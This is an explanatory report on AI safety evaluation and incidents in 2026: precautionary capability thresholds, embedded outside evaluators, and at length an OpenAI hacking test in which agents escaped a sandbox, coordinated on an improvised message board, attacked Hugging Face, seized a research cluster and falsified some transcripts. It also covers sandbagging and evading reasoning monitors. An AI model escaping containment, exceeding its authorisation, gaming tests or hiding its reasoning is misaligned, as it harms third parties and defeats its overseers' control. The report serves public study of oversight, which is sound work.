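Trials with people measure how much a model helps its users. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI tools for each of their tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. This is one reason METR later objected to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence that AI was not yet transforming the company's research. METR also criticised the survey's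 small sample and the framing of its questions.

Surveys have become more tempting as tests become too easy for new models. In a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, someone complained that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, leaving little evidence against a sudden acceleration. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence than a survey, but it takes months, and by the end the company may have a better model.

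A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability (testers call this hiding "sandbagging"). The evaluation group Apollo Research looks in models' written reasoning for signs that they recognise a test. It found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

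This could mean that Sol was worse at recognising tests, which would be good news, or that it recognised them without writing that down. Forkast, a technology news site, states the second explanation as fact, but the result fits both. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. That is mildly reassuring, but searching Sol's reasoning can only catch suspicions that it writes down.

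### From "not shown" to "cannot rule out"

Companies have also changed how they respond to unclear test results. A developer used to be able to release a model as long as no test had shown it to be dangerous, but now it adds safeguards once its tests can no longer rule out the danger.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task n times in a row. The highest success rate u that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, satisfies

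(1 − u)^n = 0.05

If a model fails a task six times out of six, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. After 60 straight failures that upper limit is still about 5%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300. Six failures therefore don't show that a model is dangerous, but they rule out very little. The calculation also assumes that the testers elicited the model's full ability and that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

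Anthropic applied the newer standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include stronger security against theft and filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

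Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out a weakness in this caution. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, including the warning signs it would test for, before it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 it had published general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise. The company could still say it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 protections, but without the detailed warning signs, readers had less to check that claim against.

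OpenAI followed in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having High ability in biology, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by then, which is good evidence for acting before the tests are conclusive.

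Precaution has drawbacks. Filters can block legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. A classification also covers only the dangers on the company's list, and it doesn't show that the safeguards work.

Companies have also been more cautious about some dangers than others. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

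METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under the standard Anthropic had used for biological weapons, that possibility would have been enough to act on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

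METR could make that comparison because it had read the private version. An embedded evaluator has broader access, similar to an employee's, and works inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. The arrangement is separate from METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which had begun earlier.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR evaluators at Anthropic have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that they can't share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

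Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and won't need approval. Anthropic is also arranging tests with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

The right to publish has varied widely, even for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked its publication but removed nothing. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes tighter terms at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in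 October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of the acceleration study.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company controlled |
|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
| Pilot inside OpenAI, July–August | Researchers had escorts; OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary; METR could not disclose what OpenAI removed |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October | Anthropic could veto publication |
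| Study of Anthropic's acceleration, November | Anthropic could remove anything non-public; METR could say so, and say which findings depended on it |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; narrow cuts that METR can challenge in public |

The latest terms are clearly better than the earlier ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften its criticism. METR takes no payment from companies for its risk assessments and secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it doesn't depend on those companies for money. But it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, though Mother Jones found METR far less independent than bank examiners are.

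Some evidence suggests that METR hasn't been too lenient with the companies it reviews. In May it published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and by August Anthropic had allowed METR a much closer look. METR has also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules, so a co-author who gets a job offer from the company under review must now withdraw from the work.

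Another objection is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Although he prefers six evaluators to none, he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and he notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

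The companies worry about leaks because evaluators may work for several competitors, and what they learn about risk can also be commercially valuable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

When evidence is kept secret, readers see only the verdict and can't tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. In September, before the embedded team started, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She thought it too early to talk about auditing, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Her standard applies to her own employer, METR, and Anthropic's cuts left the November study well short of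 it.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to catch a company that knows more than it publishes, as with the two versions of the August report. They can also find faults that staff have overlooked, and the OpenAI pilot found several in the company's monitoring system. They are less likely to help when the company doesn't know what its model can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding and the company's. An ability that surprises the people who built the model will probably also surprise evaluators who rely on the same data, unless they run their own tests.

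Companies also still grant access voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for American legislation. A law could stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report, but it would make evaluators more independent only if someone other than the company also chose them.

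## What did AI companies change after the incidents of 2026?

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 began during a safety test in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed, when the models broke into a real company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI wanted to see the most the models could do, so it left out many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use.

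Staff relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent can run code without reaching the internet. They had tested the sandbox and expected it to contain the agents, and they assumed each agent would work alone. But the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service they shared, and by 8 July some had reached the internet.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in five days. Around 700 of them took part in an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private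 collections of its code.

The attack grew out of tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for ways to cheat, and within four hours they had one that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

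The agents kept going because they had read in a published description of ExploitGym that the scorer also checks how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't do this, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were trying to get answers to the test from Hugging Face. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The later account is probably better, because it draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. But the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

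Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Others noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task but joined anyway. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

OpenAI took about a week to discover that it was responsible for the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. Later that day, the agents took control of one of the company's research clusters.

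On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while dealing with the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The scale was new, but staff had already seen most of the behaviour behind it.

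| Date | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents getting onto the internet without permission | The leaders who ran the security response in July were unaware of how significant this was |
| June | METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way | Ran Sol on ExploitGym in July with reduced safeguards |
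| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The shared service broke down, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

The 27 June decision is the hardest to defend, because the responders had worked out what was happening two weeks before the attack. In July they fixed the shared service but didn't ask why the agents kept breaking into it. The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

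OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead of "should".

METR's June test was a weaker warning. It gave OpenAI good reason to expect Sol to cheat, but the research model did most of the damage, and METR hadn't tested whether agents would work together. METR had also been partly reassured by OpenAI's apparent ability to detect serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff did detect some of it in May and June, but didn't stop it.

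OpenAI could also have examined the research model's training records before the attack. When it reviewed them afterwards, it found that the model had probed the limits of its environment increasingly often as training went on. Agents without permission to communicate had also begun sharing more serious information. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, so training had reinforced it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) as of security.

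The warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. The table lists only those that turned out to matter, not whatever false alarms the same staff were handling. OpenAI also searched the training records with monitors it had improved after the attack, so a search in May might have found less.

OpenAI couldn't have learned from its competitors' incidents, because Google and Anthropic didn't disclose them until after OpenAI's announcement. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, and Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations during tests since April.

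### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and within five days had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI did this partly because of the attack and partly because it thought its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

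On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the large run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It lifted the hold two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The evidence may have been nearly complete by then, but the public had little chance to assess it.

The new rules of 26 August were more lasting. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't used the software on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models in the Astra class, the rule applies whenever they use tools.

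OpenAI now sends its most serious alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, so they should be able to detect it. Detecting a different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

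The monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team reviewed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements may be true if the agents altered one record and the monitors read another, but the scope of the investigation did not include testing the new safeguards.

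OpenAI is also training its models to stop and ask when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its public products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that result holds up, an easy-to-use protection that OpenAI already had could have prevented much of the trouble in July, though it would also have made the test less useful for measuring the most a model can do.

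The new rules didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in August. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both the escape and those incidents may have contributed.

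OpenAI's containment failed again in September, but the company responded much faster. In the spring and early summer, agents had used the message board for weeks while staff who knew about it let the work continue. This time, OpenAI began a company-wide pause within five days of one agent's escape.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, which was also the central problem in July. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI had changed its priorities, because it gave up a product it could have sold.

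The company had financial reasons to look careful as well as fast. Bloomberg reported the next day that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 17 November it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). We can't tell from the release date when training resumed, because OpenAI may have done much of the work before the pause.

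InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both models as Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI released this model, which it considered dangerous in more ways than any it had sold before, seven weeks after news that it had held back GPT-6.1. The two decisions may be consistent, since the ratings measure what a model can do and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved. But the release was cautious only if GPT-6.2 stays within its limits much better than GPT-6.1 did.

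The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the rules that now apply. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of the research system so that staff can find the system's weaknesses first.

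OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This appears stricter than its August plan, under which staff could approve fetching live web pages for some research work, case by case. The company acknowledges that all these requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI's November figures on its research give a rough idea of how much effort this took. Between January and September, the workweeks that staff documented on safety and alignment rose by 77%. That fits the staff moves in August, but more than six of those months had passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. The count also depends on what employees recorded, and if other research grew just as fast, safety's share of the work didn't rise.

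In late November OpenAI published its models' pre-training losses, which it hopes companies can use to agree on common safety limits. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who praised how much data OpenAI had been releasing but wasn't sure that loss was the right measure for limiting the pace of AI. Pre-training loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards, including most of the persistence and cooperation that caused trouble in July.

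### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began disclosing incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI did. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic had found these cases itself, but some were about three months old by then. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

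On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability. It had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Halting the tests removed an immediate danger, but it also has a downside for safety, because the company learns less about what its next model can do.

The larger changes came in the autumn. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work and brought in METR's embedded evaluators. It also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment training. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

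Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay could halve its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can keep improving the models it already has.

The company had also paused some model launches, and it promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. It says it has fixed 18,000 security issues, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious and how many others remain.

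Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It had new investors to reassure after a year of hacking incidents, but also more to lose if they disliked the delay. Its shares rose that day, so the announcement doesn't seem to have hurt it much. Amodei was also asking Congress for laws based on principles Anthropic had started to follow voluntarily. Such laws might make everyone safer, but they would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less.

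Amodei calls his theory of why voluntary measures matter a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but Meta's chief executive was less receptive to the call for a slowdown.

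### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. On this view, each company can decide when to wait. That works only if every company notices its own problems in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

Meta also differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in releasing some models for anyone to download. In August it released one, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers for such models. Once people run a model on their own computers, Meta can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI can with GPT-6.2. But outside researchers can test downloadable models without asking permission, which is an advantage over the secrecy at other companies.

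Google disclosed its own incidents only after a newspaper asked about them. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it restricted who could use the model at first, according to Business Today. Limiting access reduces the harm customers can do, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI and mostly involved a model no customer could use.

On 29 September, all four companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

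### Which measures can outsiders confirm?

For most of the measures, the only public evidence is the companies' own statements. Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but they can't easily tell whether it is monitoring one.

| Measure | Announced | Published outside confirmation | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training models for release | 18 August | None known | No, it lasted two weeks |
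| OpenAI's wider monitoring of training and tests | 26 August | Partial: METR and Redwood examined the monitoring system and found flaws, but didn't confirm how widely OpenAI uses it | Yes, according to OpenAI in November |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | 26 August | None known | Unclear |
| OpenAI's pause in training, testing and tool use | By 25 September | None known | No, at least for GPT-6.2, which customers can use with tools |
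| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report on 28 September; OpenAI mentioned it in November | The public can see that it isn't on sale, but not the test results | Apparently, though GPT-6.2 has replaced it |
| OpenAI's ban on live internet access in frontier training | 18 November | None known | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's halt to external hacking evaluations | 31 August | None known | Unclear |
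| Anthropic's pause in riskier reinforcement learning | 31 August | None known | Probably not, since it was to last several weeks |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety work | Reported in early December | None known | Yes, and continuing, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | 30 November | None known | Yes, until at least January |

The METR and Redwood investigation can't fill many of these gaps. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, a limit that Fortune (2026) also pointed out. Their terms of reference didn't cover the warning signs in the spring or OpenAI's planned fixes, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out. They therefore confirmed what the agents did, but not most of what the staff did before or afterwards.

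The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for twice inviting them back when they said their evidence was incomplete.

METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after the Hugging Face reports came out, so waiting for such an investigation to finish would have delayed the release.

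## When does a surprise make an organisation more careful, and when does it not?

OpenAI let a hacking test continue in June 2026 after its agents misbehaved, but in September it responded to a single agent's escape with a broad pause. NASA, by contrast, reformed itself after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, but many of the reforms had lapsed by the time it lost Columbia in 2003.

### How NASA got used to danger

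For years, engineers had been finding damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Then, on Challenger, hot gas escaped through one of those joints. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how the engineers came to accept the damage. According to the publisher's summary of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that the cause was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from them.

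Shuttle engineers found damage that the design didn't allow for. They studied it, tried a fix such as extra heat-resistant putty, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Each safe return made the previous decision look right, and engineers could compare new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

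The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan points out in *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two accidents, that a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the problem was solved. Engineers thought unusually bad damage was unlikely to recur, and they took frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying when the danger was ambiguous.

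Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. That record was too short to show that the shuttle was reliable, because 24 successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of almost 12% per flight.

The O-ring problem was well known at NASA, which reviewed every launch at four levels. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so they mostly approved what the engineers had already decided. The internal safety office couldn't run its own tests, and an outside safety panel visited too rarely. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure concealed how serious the problem was even though individuals were open about it. Following the rules made things worse in one respect, since staff who had completed every required step felt they had done all they could.

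After the Challenger accident, NASA replaced managers, tracked faults more carefully and gave astronauts a say in launches. A presidential commission also told it to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety teams still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Then Congress and the White House cut NASA's budget, while building the International Space Station brought new deadlines. NASA reduced its safety staff again, and a run of successful flights made the cuts seem reasonable.

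Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, programme manager Ron Dittemore still doubted that foam was the cause and said, "We were comfortable with it". Many people at NASA believed reforms had made it a completely different agency from the one that launched Challenger.

Vaughan warns that hindsight distorts this history too, because nobody can count the accidents the reforms prevented. Still, her account fits OpenAI's decision in early July 2026 to patch its shared service and resume the hacking tests.

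### Why a narrow escape can be reassuring

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An organisation can learn from it without suffering the damage. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat near misses as warnings by asking students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but quite differently after a failure, which means they were judging the manager partly on luck.

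The second set of experiments tested people's own choices. Participants ran a simulated planetary rover whose wheels could be damaged, and students received payoffs. Everyone read a page describing data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley removed its final paragraph, about near misses, for the comparison group. People who read that paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option.

This could in principle be sensible, because a safe record is evidence of lower risk when the true odds are unknown. Suppose a homeowner thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, which averages 25%. After three years without a flood, the lower figure looks more likely, and the average falls to about 17%.

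Dillon and Tinsley's results didn't support this explanation well. Participants with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. The researchers suggested that the feeling came from quick associations with a good outcome, while the estimate came from more deliberate reasoning. If so, giving people better statistics won't necessarily make them more careful.

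An experiment about hurricane risk showed the same effect. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes how about 100 MBA students and other volunteers imagined they had bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about earlier near misses, another heard of one in the previous year, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. All three groups then decided whether to buy flood insurance.

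Across the research, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, with some buying none, and were less willing to evacuate in a second scenario. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the public. This matters for AI companies because they often answer worries about a dangerous test by citing the expertise of the people running it.

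**The effect can reverse.** In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) extended the work to choices about a house, a cruise and an oil rig. They found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. A homeowner whose house survives a mudslide because of where the trees stood can conclude that the house is safe, or that only a few trees saved it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that people who see the event as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions than those who see it as a disaster they avoided. Visible harm makes people more likely to see it as a disaster that almost happened.

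Evidence from real disasters is more mixed than the experiments. In 1996 some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. Dillon recounts that when Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that people who had narrowly escaped a wildfire felt less at risk afterwards but intended to take more precautions. However, people may not follow through on their intentions, and someone deciding for their own household doesn't face an employer's deadlines.

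OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits the experimental results, since it reacted strongly only after its agents had visibly hurt someone. But the July attack was also much larger and exposed the company to public criticism, and either could explain the stronger reaction.

### Can a good culture prevent accidents?

Some organisations seem to learn from small failures. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which had fewer serious accidents than one would expect from such dangerous work. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe built on this research in their 2001 book *Managing the Unexpected*. They argued that such high-reliability organisations treat small failures as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most about a problem make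 the decision.

In a well-known story from this research, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can destroy a jet engine, so the officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched. The next day they held a ceremony to praise the sailor for admitting his mistake. People who see a colleague rewarded for a report that disrupted operations are more likely to make such a report themselves.

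Leaders can help an organisation notice its near misses. NASA recognised more of them when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project, according to research described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, called finding faults before anything happens "the gold standard".

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will produce accidents however good their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light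 in the control room suggested it had closed.

Perrow thought no way of organising could solve both problems. People near the equipment need freedom to respond to failures that nobody predicted, but in a fast-moving system everyone has to follow central instructions exactly. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because they are extra parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

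The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many close calls, some of them caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. The alarm was wired incorrectly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so pilots there received the signal to take off in nuclear-armed planes. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better.

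Perrow's theory includes no precise measure of complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to say that the system must have had plenty of both. High-reliability research has a weakness too, since an organisation without accidents may simply have been lucky.

The attack on Hugging Face was partly a Perrow accident, because the agents interacted in a way nobody had planned, during a test meant to improve safety. But it wasn't tightly coupled, because OpenAI's responders had two weeks' warning. A more cautious culture could probably have prevented it. Prevention will be harder if future agents do the same damage in an hour.

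### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

Even when an organisation acts on a warning, others can learn the wrong lesson. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right.

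OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell found that readers considered the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of a version half the size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

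Two recent graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August, made with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. This weakened the case for continuing to withhold the original. It also makes the lack of misuse more informative, because criminals who wanted such a model could have obtained one.

From the start, critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the episode became a standard example of exaggerated fear. People still cite it when a company restricts a new model, usually by saying that OpenAI once called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". They leave out that OpenAI said it was uncertain and that it released the model within nine months.

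OpenAI expected more misuse of GPT-2 than occurred. Jack Clark, who was its policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that imagining a technically possible harm doesn't let anyone predict when it will arrive or how severe it will be. OpenAI's fear was early and somewhat too large, but it wasn't absurd. By 2024 the company was reporting that propagandists used its much stronger models, though they rarely reached many people.

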